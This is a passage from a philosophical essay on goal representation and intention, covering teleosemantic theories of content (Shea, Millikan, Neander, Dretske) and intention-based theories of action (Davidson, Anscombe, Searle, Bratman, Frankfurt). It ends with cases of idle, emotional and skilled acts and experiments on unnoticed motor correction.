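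By the definition used here, *t* is a goal representation because it specifies an outcome and steers the machine towards it. It matters that *t* is a separate part of the mechanism. Changing only *t* to 6 would send Shea's machine to 6. A cart might also come to rest at 10 because the floor dips there, but nothing in the cart would specify 10. *t* can play this role even if its value stays the same for years. Shea classes states like *r* as descriptive and states like *t* as directive.

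Shea reviews stricter standards set by other philosophers. Imogen Dickie requires a system with a directive state to detect when it has reached the result and then stop, which the machine does. Carolyn Price requires a goal to work through a range of behaviours, which the system selects to suit the circumstances. The machine hardly meets this standard, since it can only go left or right at various speeds and would not change course to get round a wall in its way.

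Several additions would make *t* more like a desire or an intention. The toy machine heads for the power source even when its battery is full, whereas people seem to have a brain state that responds to whether they need sugar and helps them get it. They can then pursue sugar through different movements, each controlled by a separate motor command. Shea also describes systems that can use one state in two ways. A rat has *place cells*, brain cells that are each active at a particular location. He supposes, for illustration, that a place cell could represent where the rat is when the senses activate it, and where to go next when it is active as part of a planned route. Many animals can also rank conflicting goals. A creature capable of practical reasoning can work out new goals too. If it wants one thing and believes that another would bring it about, it can pursue the second. The toy machine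 has only one target, so it never has to choose between goals or work out a new one.

### Flies, food or small dark things

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Jerry Fodor asked what the state that triggers the snap represents. If all the small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things helped frogs equally. He argued that natural selection could not have favoured one over the other, so nothing determines what the state represents.

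The usual reply is that natural selection is a causal process. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts only for the pumping, because that kept our ancestors alive. Likewise, flies keep a frog alive because they are nutritious, not because they are small and dark.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is not enough. Frogs got their food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the appearance of the flies and their food value helped to cause the selection of the mechanism. Philosophers have therefore chosen different parts of this process:

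- For Millikan, the state represents frog food, since snapping helped frogs only when there was food where they snapped.
- Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to how things look and can't detect nutrients.
- Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that the state represents small, dark, moving food.

These answers differ on when the frog is mistaken. If it snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, it misrepresents the speck on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for mistakes, as when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

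Shea looks for the correlation that most directly explains how the mechanism succeeds. The frog's state correlates with small dark things, but that explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small dark things are often flies. The state's correlation with flies at a particular place explains the feeding without that extra step. This favours a content like "fly over there", though Shea admits that nothing determines whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". The toy machine has the same problem, because *t* might represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching. Shea thinks we should expect this in simple systems, and that more varied use makes content more definite. If an animal learns to pick the larger number across many kinds of collection, its state represents number, because that is what the rewarded choices had in common.

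Some vagueness about what frogs represent seems harmless. It matters more if a history of success is supposed to provide everything an intention would. People's aims can be vague too, as with Butterfill's runners who haven't settled how they hope to catch the bus. But someone can want specifically to catch a fly and have no interest in food.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show that the way a state benefits an animal can have little to do with what seems to attract it. A mutation makes the kimu respond to red, and they climb hills to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state represents a direction with fewer snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk straight up to a red flag planted in a crowd of them. On Neander's theory the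 state represents red. Shea agrees with Millikan on this case, provided that the kimu are as simple as his other examples and we don't imagine them consciously seeing red.

I would say the kimu's climbing is for avoiding snorf, in that this is its function, but its aim, if it has one, is to see red. Neander's theory allows that description. A theory that derives a state's content directly from the benefit makes it much harder to say that an animal's aim differs from the function of its behaviour.

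### What a history explains about one peck

A different objection is that history explains why the bird has a habit of pecking at red pellets but doesn't explain this particular peck. The bird's nerves and muscles seem to explain the peck. If another bird had the same nerve connections by accident, it would peck in the same way.

Dretske took this worry seriously in the case of people. *It Is What You Think* quotes his remark that the fact that his beliefs are beliefs may seem as irrelevant to what he does as the fact that a brick was made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window. The brick breaks the window because of its weight and speed, regardless of where it was made.

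He answers with his distinction between causes. Programming done years ago is still part of the reason why moving a mouse moves a cursor. In the same way, past rewards are part of the reason why seeing a pellet made the bird peck just now, although they did not trigger the peck.

But a critic can accept all of this and still deny that the *meaning* of the bird's state explains anything. The connection grew stronger because, on a series of occasions, there were pellets and the bird ate them. Those events also gave the state its function, and so its meaning. The meaning therefore seems to have come too late to strengthen the connection. I think this is a serious difficulty for Dretske, who wanted a state's meaning to be a structuring cause of behaviour.

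Shea argues, more modestly, that contents help to explain behaviour, and leaves open whether they cause anything. If a square peg won't go into a round hole, its squareness explains why, even if the detailed forces between the peg and the hole are what cause this. Similarly, the fact that *r* correctly represents the toy machine's position helps to explain why the machine reaches the power source from many different starting points. A list of the voltages in its circuits on one journey would not show what the successful journeys have in common.

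The toy machine also suggests that the objection confuses how a state guides behaviour with what the state is about. When *t* is 10, its present value helps to drive the wheels, however it was set. We need the machine's history to explain why 10 is the right place for it to reach. So a function-based account can accept that a present state guides behaviour and use the past to determine what that state is about. The bird may have no state like *t*, in which case its history still explains what the pecking is for, but the bird need not represent eating as a goal.

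### Very simple systems

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from light because doing so helped its ancestors. On many versions of teleosemantics, the state that makes it swim away represents light. In *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, de Souza Filho collects objections that this counts far too many things as representations, including Kim Sterelny's worry that saliva would represent food. Millikan accepts that some bacteria have representations, and calls such cases "the most humble sorts of limiting cases of intentionality".

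De Souza Filho proposes a further condition, that the organism's senses must produce the same state whenever the same external feature is present, even though the stimulation reaching them varies. Human vision does something like this when a table seems to stay the same size as we walk away from it. The condition would exclude creatures that merely react to the stimulation they receive.

Shea also excludes some of the simplest cases, because he requires robust outcomes as well as a history. A root that grows towards water reacts only to the water that reaches it, so it doesn't represent where water is. But a plant with two ways of detecting nightfall could well have internal states that represent the time of day and direct its flowers to close. A thermostat with two kinds of sensor can have representations too, though Shea admits that mentioning them would add little or nothing to an ordinary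 causal explanation of its behaviour.

John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, objects that systems like these are too simple to have real representations. On Shea's account of his view, a system with real representations must at least have a model that it can use independently of what it is sensing now, as an animal might when it plans a route before setting off. Shea replies that this confuses how we find out that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain the orbit of Mercury but not the path of a cannonball, yet relativity applies to the cannonball too. Similarly, he argues, the features that make representations useful in explaining how an animal plans a route also exist in simpler systems, even where we could explain the behaviour without mentioning representations.

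On Shea's theory, not every flexible response involves representations. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body, using different limbs. If a set of separate reflexes produces the wiping, the frog achieves the result without representing it. Finding out whether reflexes do produce it requires experiments on the frog's nervous system, because observing the wiping is not enough.

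I think this is a good defence of Shea's claim about representation, but it makes representation less useful as a test of agency. If a plant can have a state that directs it to close its flowers, having a directive state can't be enough to make something an agent, unless we count the plant as an agent. Dretske's learning requirement would exclude most such plants, but Shea doesn't need to exclude them because he is explaining representation, not action.

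### Beliefs, desires and things never done before

Shea leaves beliefs, desires and conscious states outside his theory because, he says, the simpler cases are hard enough. He does not argue that the content of these states must have a different source. But he thinks that giving and assessing reasons may affect what people's thoughts are about, and he is unsure whether his account could extend that far. The toy machine's target is therefore not meant as a small-scale model of a human intention.

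Papineau applies teleosemantics to desires. A desire for water has the specific function of getting water into the body, and it fulfils this function once the person drinks, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good. The desire's content is the result it has the function of bringing about, which need not be survival or reproduction.

This works well for thirst, but people also want things that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. No desire of that kind has succeeded before, so on Papineau's basic account it would have no content the first time someone had it. He could answer that its parts, such as the concepts of dancing and carrots, get their content from their use in other beliefs and desires. But according to the encyclopedia,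 he would then need a principled reason why some desires get their content from their own history and others from their parts. Millikan can allow for novelty through derived functions, as she does with the chameleon's new colour pattern.

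## Intentions: what must be present when an agent acts

If someone dances around a magnolia tree wearing carrots as horns, we would naturally ask what she has in mind as she dances to find out what the dance is for, since she is not repeating something that worked before. Intention-based theories start from cases like this, but they differ on what must be present when she acts: a desire and a belief, a separate state called an intention, a commitment to a plan, or a certain kind of knowledge of what she is doing.

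### Davidson: reasons, causes and descriptions

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) asks what distinguishes the things a person does from the things that happen to them. He describes a morning when he got up, washed, went downstairs, stumbled on the edge of a rug, and spilled his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Some of these were things he did, but the stumble happened to him.

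Davidson's answer starts from acting for a reason, the subject of his 1963 paper. Whenever someone acts for a reason, he says, they have a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views and anything else that favours doing something. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without believing that it is worth doing, as when a man gives in to a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action.

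Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He has a reason to signal, but he may only be waving to a friend. If he is signalling, he raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal, and Davidson thinks only a causal account has explained this "because".

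One action can have several descriptions, and a reason may explain it under only some of them. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. He therefore ties a primary reason to a description. A primary reason for an action described as *d* must combine a pro attitude towards actions that have some property with a belief that this action, described as *d*, has that property.

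If *d* is "flipping the switch" and the property is turning on the light, the condition holds, because Davidson wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. If *d* is "alerting the prowler", the condition fails, because he has no belief that what he is doing fits that description. The same event is therefore intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the man is Polonius.

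In 1971 Davidson used this to say which events are actions. A person is the agent of an event if what they did is intentional under at least one description. He tests the idea on spilled coffee:

- He spills the coffee on purpose.
- He spills it on purpose but thinks it is tea. Spilling the *coffee* is unintentional, but it is still his action, because he meant to spill what was in the cup.
- Someone jiggles his hand. The coffee spills, but he has not acted.

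Mistakes also count as actions. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a person who misreads a sign is still reading it, and they intended to read it.

Every action has many effects, so any theory of purpose must identify which of them the action was for. When the dog barks at the back door, it makes a noise, perhaps wakes a neighbour, and gets the door opened. Function-based accounts pick out the effect that has sustained the habit. Davidson's account picks out the effect the agent wanted and expected, but it does not apply to the dog because he denied that dogs have beliefs.

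### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). Davidson could give a reason if asked, "Why are you flipping that switch?" If asked why he was alerting the prowler, he would say that he didn't know he was, and the question would not apply.

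It is difficult to say which sense of "Why?" Anscombe means. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has said why they did it, but has given a cause and not a reason. If we say that the relevant question asks for a reason for acting, we have to explain what a reason for acting is, and Anscombe warns in her summary of the danger of moving in a circle.

Unlike Davidson, Anscombe holds that the intention is a part or aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it, as Richter puts it in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*. To say that the driver is signalling is to say what he is doing in raising his arm. Davidson agrees that this redescription explains the movement, but he argues that it does so only because it assumes the driver raised his arm for that reason. Anscombe's followers need a non-causal way to distinguish the reason he acted on from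 one he merely had.

Anscombe and Davidson also differ on what an agent must know. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. Davidson describes a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, and who can't tell whether the lowest sheets are taking the ink. Davidson says that if they are, the man may be making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that an agent must know of everything he does intentionally. It is compatible with the weaker claim, which Davidson accepts, that the agent must know what he is doing under *some* description, such as writing.

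### Searle and Bratman: intention as a separate state

Davidson at first thought he could do without intentions as separate states. When someone goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he wants to please her and believes that going will do so, and Davidson thought nothing more was needed. He changed his mind because people can intend to do things and never begin. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer, so there is no action for the intention to be an aspect of. He adds that almost any action has a stage when part of it is intended but not yet done. A person who has written the first letter of the word "action" still intends to write the rest, much as they did just before starting.

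According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later philosophers have followed Davidson in treating intending as a mental state, though some Anscombeans resist. Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to "Why are you doing B?" A man holding a saw could explain himself equally well by saying that he is building a squirrel house or that he is going to build one.

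John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), called an intention for the future a *prior intention*. McDowell (2011) explains that a prior intention may never lead to an action, because the person may forget it or change their mind. Someone who suddenly hits a man has no prior intention, only an *intention in action*.

For Searle, an intention in action represents a bodily movement and itself as the cause of that movement. If someone else lifts my arm as I am about to raise it, the arm goes up but my intention is not satisfied. The intention can also occur without the movement. Searle borrows a case from William James, in which a patient with no feeling in one arm closes his eyes and tries to raise the arm while somebody secretly holds it down. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that the arm has not moved.

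Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) emphasises the commitment that distinguishes an intention from a desire. Suppose a woman wants both to visit her sister this weekend and to finish her tax return, and decides on the visit. She still wants to finish the return, but the question of what to do is settled. She looks up trains, turns down an invitation for Saturday, and doesn't reconsider unless something changes. Wanting to visit would not by itself have settled the question or led her to do these things. She can also rationally want two things she knows to be incompatible, but she can't rationally intend both.

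Bratman used this last point against the Simple View, which holds that we must intend whatever we do intentionally. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. He hits one, and he does so intentionally, since he was trying to and has the skill. But if he had intended to hit that target, he would also have intended to hit the other, and so would have intended two things he knew he could not both do. Bratman concludes that the player intended something, but not to hit that target. Di Nucci reports in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that few philosophers now accept the Simple View. Acting intentionally may therefore require some intention, but not an intention to do that particular act, which matters for skilled and idle acts.

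We can put the four theories in a rough order, from the least demanding to the most:

| Theory | What it requires when the agent acts | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A state that represents a movement and causes it | A prior decision |
| Davidson (1963) | A pro attitude and a belief that together favour the action and cause it | A separate state of intending |
| Anscombe | Knowledge, without observation, of what one is doing | An inner state that causes the movement |
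| Bratman | For planned action, a commitment that settles the question and fits the agent's other plans | An intention to do exactly what one does |

The order would change if we asked which creatures could qualify, because Davidson excluded dogs and Anscombe apparently did not. Yet her requirement of self-knowledge sounds harder for a dog to meet.

### The argument from accident

These theorists disagree about what an intention is, but a simple argument makes the general approach attractive:

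1. Doing something is different from having it happen by accident.
2. Only an intention, present when the agent acts, makes this difference.
3. So nothing is an action unless such an intention is present.

Davidson's example of spilled coffee shows why the first premise must be worded carefully. If a man means to spill tea but the cup holds coffee, he spills the coffee by accident, but he has still acted. The premise should therefore say that every action includes something the agent does not do by accident. The example also supports the second premise. The cup may tip in exactly the same way when somebody jiggles his hand, but an intention to spill anything seems to be missing.

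Function theorists deny the second premise, because an effect that explains why a behaviour persists is no accident either. Suppose a dog barks out of habit whenever it sees a closed door, and has this habit only because its barking used to bring people to the door. When someone comes and opens the door, that isn't luck. Suppose another dog barks at thunder just as its owner happens to go outside. Neither dog intended to get out, but the door opens by accident only for the second. Function theorists can reply similarly when an animal misleads another without intending to.

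This refutes the second premise as it stands. But it doesn't show that the habitual barking is an action, because many things that happen in an animal, such as a heart pumping blood or a sleeping person breathing, are neither accidents nor actions. Someone who favours intentions can therefore revise the premise to say that only an intention makes an event the *agent's own* doing. The revised premise is more plausible, but it no longer follows from the contrast with accidents, so it needs a separate argument.

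### The climber's hand

Even if the right attitudes cause the right movement, the result may not be an action. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He has a primary reason for letting go, and it causes his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally.

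Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In a different sort of case, from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman wanted this death and caused it, but few people would say he killed his victim intentionally.

David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the course that the agent reasoned they would. The gunman expected a bullet, not the pigs, to kill his victim, so this condition rules out his case, or at least makes it doubtful that he killed intentionally. It does not help with the climber, because the problem in his case arises between his attitudes and the movement of his own hand. Adding that his want and belief must first cause a desire to loosen his hold does not help either. We would still have to explain how they caused that desire and how it caused his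 hand to open, and nervousness could interfere at either step.

In 1963 Davidson believed that he could eventually define "the right way" of causing an action without using the idea of intention. Ten years later he despaired of doing so. He still thought that reasons cause actions, but his account of acting with an intention now contained the phrase "in the right way" without defining it. That is a serious gap in a theory meant to identify which events are intentional.

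Di Nucci points out that both examples persuade us because the agent lacks control. The climber loses control of his hand, and nobody controls the frightened pigs. If action requires control, being caused by the right attitudes cannot be enough to make something an action. Di Nucci admits that causal theorists may be able to explain why control seems to matter without making it a separate condition. Some require the agent's mental states to guide and sustain the movement for as long as it lasts. Di Nucci thinks these repairs fail. Although the requirement does exclude the climber, whose want causes a tremor but does not guide it, causal theorists still have to explain what guidance is.

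### Frankfurt on guidance

In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Harry Frankfurt argues against causal theories of action. He accepts that actions have causes, but denies that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action. If a theory describes only what came before a movement, the movement could fit the theory even if the person lost all connection with their body just as it began. Frankfurt asks instead whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens.

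An agent can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but is ready and able to intervene. The car is under the driver's guidance all the way down. According to Di Nucci, it matters that guidance can be passive because if guiding a movement were itself a further action, we would be explaining action in terms of action.

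The idea fits the climber well. Suppose the rope had caught on his fingers as his grip gave way. A climber letting go on purpose would have shaken it free, but the unnerved climber was not ready to do that.

Frankfurt also argues that guidance does not depend on intention, using the example of a spider that directs its own legs across a table. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out the argument in steps. What a spider does differs from what merely happens to it, and the same difference exists in people. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in spiders. Since the difference is the same in people, intention cannot explain it in them either.

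*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by long detours, losing sight of it on the way, which is hard to explain unless something in the spider keeps track of where the prey is. That would be a goal representation at most, and it might fall well short of an intention, but it makes the premise that spiders lack intentions less obvious.

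One could also deny that the difference is the same in spiders and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several levels of action and puts the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider below intentional action. Perhaps people need intentions for the kind of action typical of them, while spiders act in a simpler way. This position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it must give up the claim that *all* action needs an intention.

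Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a robot to make a similar argument against Searle. Searle holds that raising one's arm differs from having someone else lift it because an intention causes the first. But a robot that raises its arm differs in a similar way from a robot whose arm someone lifts. Hauser argues that either the robot has intentions or intention doesn't explain the difference. Either way, he concludes, the robot acts when it raises its arm. As with the spider, the argument depends on the two differences being of the same kind, and Searle could reply that they only look alike.

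Frankfurt needs the guidance to be the agent's, since the mechanism that corrects our breathing during sleep guides it in much the same way. Guidance also requires a standard for when to correct a movement. The coasting driver is satisfied with the car's direction, presumably because it leads where the driver wants to go. Another driver, who wanted to turn off at the next junction, would steer. Readiness to correct a movement shows who is in control of it, but something else must determine what counts as going wrong. An intention does this for the driver, while a simpler goal representation or the function of its walking could do it for the spider.

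Later philosophers have extended Frankfurt's idea to passive, automatic and habitual actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds their versions problematic and recommends taking up another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements are inherently different. According to the paper, Anscombe's work takes this difference seriously.

### Intentions as states with a function

Function-based and intention-based accounts can agree about what an intention is. On a view like Millikan's, an intention is a state whose function is to bring about what it represents. The mechanism that produces such states in people has persisted because such states have often brought about what they represented.

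This also covers the dancer at the magnolia tree, because the mechanism gives her intention a derived function even if no one has had such an intention before.

The definition suggests what "the right way" might mean for the climber. An alarm clock that wakes someone by falling on their head produces the result it is for, but it does not work as an alarm. Similarly, past intentions usually succeeded by directing people's muscles and correcting their movements, and making people tremble played no part in that success. The climber's want led to the result it represented, but not in the way that explains why people have such states. This describes the right way without mentioning intentional action, which Davidson had given up hope of doing. However, the description relies on history. If an accidental duplicate of a climber let go of the rope on purpose a minute after coming into existence,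 it would have no past successes to show that this was the right way.

The definition is also too broad, because it covers things that are not intentions. The target in Shea's toy machine has the function of bringing the machine to the place it represents, and a beaver's tail splash has the function of making other beavers dive. Function theorists can borrow from Bratman to say what more an intention needs. The same state could also have the functions of settling what to do, prompting a search for means and excluding incompatible plans. Anscombe would reject the starting point, since she did not think an intention was a state behind the action.

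Suppose Ashwin gives Sarah lilies, intending to cheer her up. On Butterfill's reconstruction of Millikan, he believes that she likes lilies if her liking them is a condition for the gift to fulfil that intention in the normal way. A function theorist who defines beliefs this way can agree with Davidson, in every case, about which considerations explain what people do. The two will still disagree about why those considerations explain it, and no example of a person acting on a belief will settle that. Because this definition of belief relies on Ashwin's intention, function theorists need to explain intentions as well.

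But people who agree on what an intention is can still disagree about whether every purposive act needs one. By this definition, the dog barking to reach the garden may have an intention, while the dog barking out of habit does not. Someone who thinks that a function is enough for a purpose will say that both dogs bark to get out, and that intentions are one of several ways for behaviour to acquire a purpose. Someone who thinks that a purpose requires representing the result will say that only the first dog barks to get out, and can accept that natural selection and learning gave it the ability to represent the garden.

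## Skilled, idle and expressive acts without a matching intention

Frankfurt's argument about spiders depends on spiders having no intentions. People certainly have them, so human behaviour is a better test of the claim that every action needs an intention. If a person acts without any intention, the claim is false.

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, thinks that acts without a matching intention are common. He complains that philosophers concentrate on actions that people choose based on their beliefs and desires, and so neglect actions that are habitual, rapid, skilled or directly caused by emotion. He suggests this is partly because we explain these actions by beliefs and desires so readily that we wrongly accept the explanation, even for our own actions. If he is right, what people later say about their aims is weak evidence. But someone can act without weighing beliefs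 and desires and still have an intention in Searle's less demanding sense, so the cases need to be examined separately.

### Idle movements

People often move their tongues about in their mouths without noticing. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), called such acts *sub-intentional*, because the person does them but they are not intentional under any description. They are a more serious problem for Davidson than his example of unknowingly alerting a prowler by flipping a switch, since in that case he knew he was flipping the switch. If we asked a woman absorbed in a newspaper why she was moving her tongue, she might say she hadn't realised she was, and Anscombe's question would then not apply. Yet the movement doesn't seem merely to happen to her, as it would if a dentist pushed her tongue aside.

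Helen Steward defends the view that such movements are actions in *Sub-intentional actions and the over-mentalization of agency* (2009). According to Cohen's *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015), Steward later held that a movement of this kind is up to the person only if whatever causes it is subordinate to the person's conscious systems, so that the person can consciously alter or prevent the movement. The newspaper reader can stop her tongue as soon as she notices it moving, but she can't do this with a hiccup.

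This condition seems too broad. A person who is awake can hold her breath, but that doesn't make her ordinary breathing an action. *Agentially Controlled Action* raises the same difficulty for any theory that counts a movement as an action just because the person could intervene, since people can often override movements that a bodily subsystem controls.

Cohen has a more elaborate counterexample. Without Jones's knowledge, Black has put a chip in her brain that makes her foot jiggle at the press of a button, unless she intends to keep it still. Black presses the button while Jones is concentrating on an exam, and her foot jiggles. Jones could have prevented this, so it meets Steward's condition, but if the jiggling is up to anyone, it is up to Black. Steward could add that other people's intentions must play no direct part. Cohen answers that a stray electromagnetic field might take Black's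 place, and the jiggling would still not be up to Jones.

Cohen concludes that nothing is up to a person without a conscious intention, but the example shows only that being able to stop a movement doesn't make it one's own. Something other than an intention might be missing. On John Hyman's theory, which *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses critically, a human action results from the integrated operation of a person's cognitive and motor systems, and intention is not part of the definition. The chip seems to interfere with that integration, while the reader's tongue presumably moves because of it. Hyman would still need a definition of "integrated" that excludes breathing.

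An intention theorist could instead argue that the reader does have a brief, unnoticed intention to move her tongue. Searle's account allows this, because his intentions in action need no prior decision. But the only evidence for the intention is the movement itself. Anyone who infers an intention whenever a movement seems to be the person's own has made it true by definition that such movements involve intentions.

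An idle movement, such as a reader moving their tongue, may have no purpose on function-based accounts either. Some fidgeting perhaps persists because it relieves boredom, which would give it a function. But a tongue can also move without serving any function, and we would still say that the reader was moving it. Having a purpose is not enough to make something an action, since breathing during sleep has one, and the reader's case suggests that it may not be necessary either.

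### Acting out of anger

Suppose a man tears up a photograph of a woman who has betrayed him. He does it simply because he is furious, and doesn't expect it to hurt her or even to make him feel better.

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse used the term *arational* for actions such as gouging out the eyes in a portrait from hatred, kicking a door that won't shut, and rolling around in a dead spouse's clothes from grief. According to *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015), Hursthouse held that people do these things intentionally but not for a reason, and that being in the grip of an emotion explains them better than a belief and a desire do.

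Davidson counts urges as pro attitudes, even an urge to drink paint, so he can reply that the man had an urge to tear up the photograph and believed he was tearing it up, and that these states caused him to do it. Michael Smith and Peter Goldie have defended explanations by belief and desire against Hursthouse's challenge. In Nicholas Bloom's version of the defence, an arational action either meets Davidson's conditions or isn't intentional.

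Scarantino and Nielsen think the defence fails because a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional action. The urge explains very little by itself, since we understand why the man had it only when we learn that he was angry.

Hursthouse counts the act as intentional, and the man plainly meant to tear the photograph. If the paper had been too stiff, he would have tried harder or found some scissors. He had no further aim, but Anscombe allows for that, because someone can answer "Why?" with "for no particular reason" and still be acting intentionally. Arational actions are therefore a problem for theories that require a reason for every intentional act, but not for the claim about intention.

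*Emotional Actions Without Goals* argues that behaviour is an action if the agent organised it, and that an agent can organise behaviour without a coherent grasp of its aim. A widow rolling in her husband's clothes might be unable to say what she was trying to achieve, though she presumably intended to lie down on the clothes.

### Two targets at once

In Bratman's (1984) *Two Faces of Intention*, a player of two linked video games has intentions, but apparently none that matches what he does. Bratman builds up to this case in stages. First, a skilled player who doubts that he will succeed aims at a target and hits it, and we can readily say that he intended to. Next, he plays two separate games, one with each hand, and could intend to hit both targets. Bratman then links the games so that both machines shut down if the player is about to hit the two targets together. Hitting either target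 earns a reward, so trying for both is still the player's best chance, and he hits target 1.

The argument depends on our using intentions as parts of plans. A plan is little use if we believe we can't carry it out, so it would be irrational for the player to intend to hit each target, although it is sensible to try for each.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the only thing the player does intentionally is hit *one of the two targets*, which he could intend without inconsistency. Bratman agrees that this would correctly describe someone who fired a single shot at two targets standing close together. In the video games, however, each target separately guides the player's attempt to hit it. He adjusts his aim by watching target 1 and stops when he sees that he has hit target 1. Another objection is that the reward makes it worthwhile to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman answers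 that the player has to *try* to hit each target, which he can do without intending to hit each.

The player must still intend something, such as to try for each target, so the case doesn't show that people can act with no intention.

The player's case is more awkward for Searle. He argued for intentions in action by citing William James's patient, who tries to raise an arm that somebody is secretly holding down. Bratman replies that the patient shows at most that action involves a *volition*, or act of willing, and that Searle calls this an intention without arguing for it. The player can rationally will to hit each target, but he can't rationally intend to hit each one.

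One state in the player steers one hand towards target 1, and another steers the other hand towards target 2. These states are goal representations, but by Bratman's standard they are not intentions. So even in a deliberate human act, the state that specifies the result and guides the hand need not be an intention to bring about that result.

### Fluent skill

Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what experts do doesn't require even a representation of a goal. On his account, which draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a good tennis player absorbed in a game feels that her body is out of position and moves in a way that eases the feeling. She doesn't picture a result and then arrange her movements to produce it, and she need not know in advance what the right position would be.

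The speed of tennis gives this some support. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, points out that a player has very little time to decide how to return a serve, and that very fast action leaves little opportunity for conscious control. Searle replied to Dreyfus that people's intentions become broader as their skill improves. A beginner may intend to bend her knees and keep her wrist firm, while an expert just intends to return the ball. Similarly, a basketball player can intend to take a jump shot without intending to stop on the left foot, even though that is part of the shot.

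This explains how the tennis player's intention can cover the whole stroke, but it doesn't settle whether anything in her specifies the result of each adjustment. Philosophers called *radical enactivists* hold that in much intelligent behaviour, nothing in the agent specifies such results. *Intelligence involves intensionality* (Zipoli Caiani, 2022) discusses an example from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. They hold that our ancestors, before they had language, could shape stone flakes without representing what they were making, because long experience of handling stone had attuned them to adjust their movements to each piece. This is close to a function-based account, except that the toolmakers' history gives the toolmaking a goal without giving any internal state content.

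Zipoli Caiani objects that intelligent behaviour must be purposive and flexible, and that we can explain neither feature without saying how the agent represents its goal and surroundings. Someone pouring from a bottle into a glass has to take account of how much liquid is in each, but can ignore its smell. Zipoli Caiani argues only that we need to attribute contents to explain the behaviour, and doesn't claim to have shown that there are representations in the agent's head. An explicit intention has to exist in the agent, so Dreyfus's expert may not have one even if Zipoli Caiani is right.

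### Correcting a movement without noticing

Experiments can show how much of a movement people make without being aware of it. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had people draw lines straight ahead on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen instead. On normal trials, this line matched the one the person drew. On the others, the computer turned it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. To make the line in the mirror look straight, people had to draw at an angle in the opposite direction, and they consistently did. With a turn of 10 degrees and a line 20 centimetres long, the hand would finish about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

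After each trial, the experimenters asked which way the hand had moved. People grossly underestimated how far it had deviated. Nine people misjudged even the direction, while four got it right. In a second session, people answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed and again did poorly, which suggests that the difficulty wasn't just in putting the movement into words.

The split between nine and four is weak evidence, because there were only thirteen subjects and the researchers grouped them after the experiment. The finding that people correct movements without noticing is better supported. Pacherie cites other experiments in which people pointed accurately at a target that moved as they reached for it, without noticing either its movement or their own corrections.

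The people at the tablet were still acting intentionally, since they knew they were drawing and meant the line to look straight. Their adjustments counted as corrections because of this aim, since a line that veers left has gone wrong only if it was meant to go straight ahead. Davidson can therefore say that they acted intentionally under the description "drawing a straight line", and that he never required them to know everything their hands were doing. The experiment is evidence against a stricter theory, on which people must consciously intend each feature of a movement they control.

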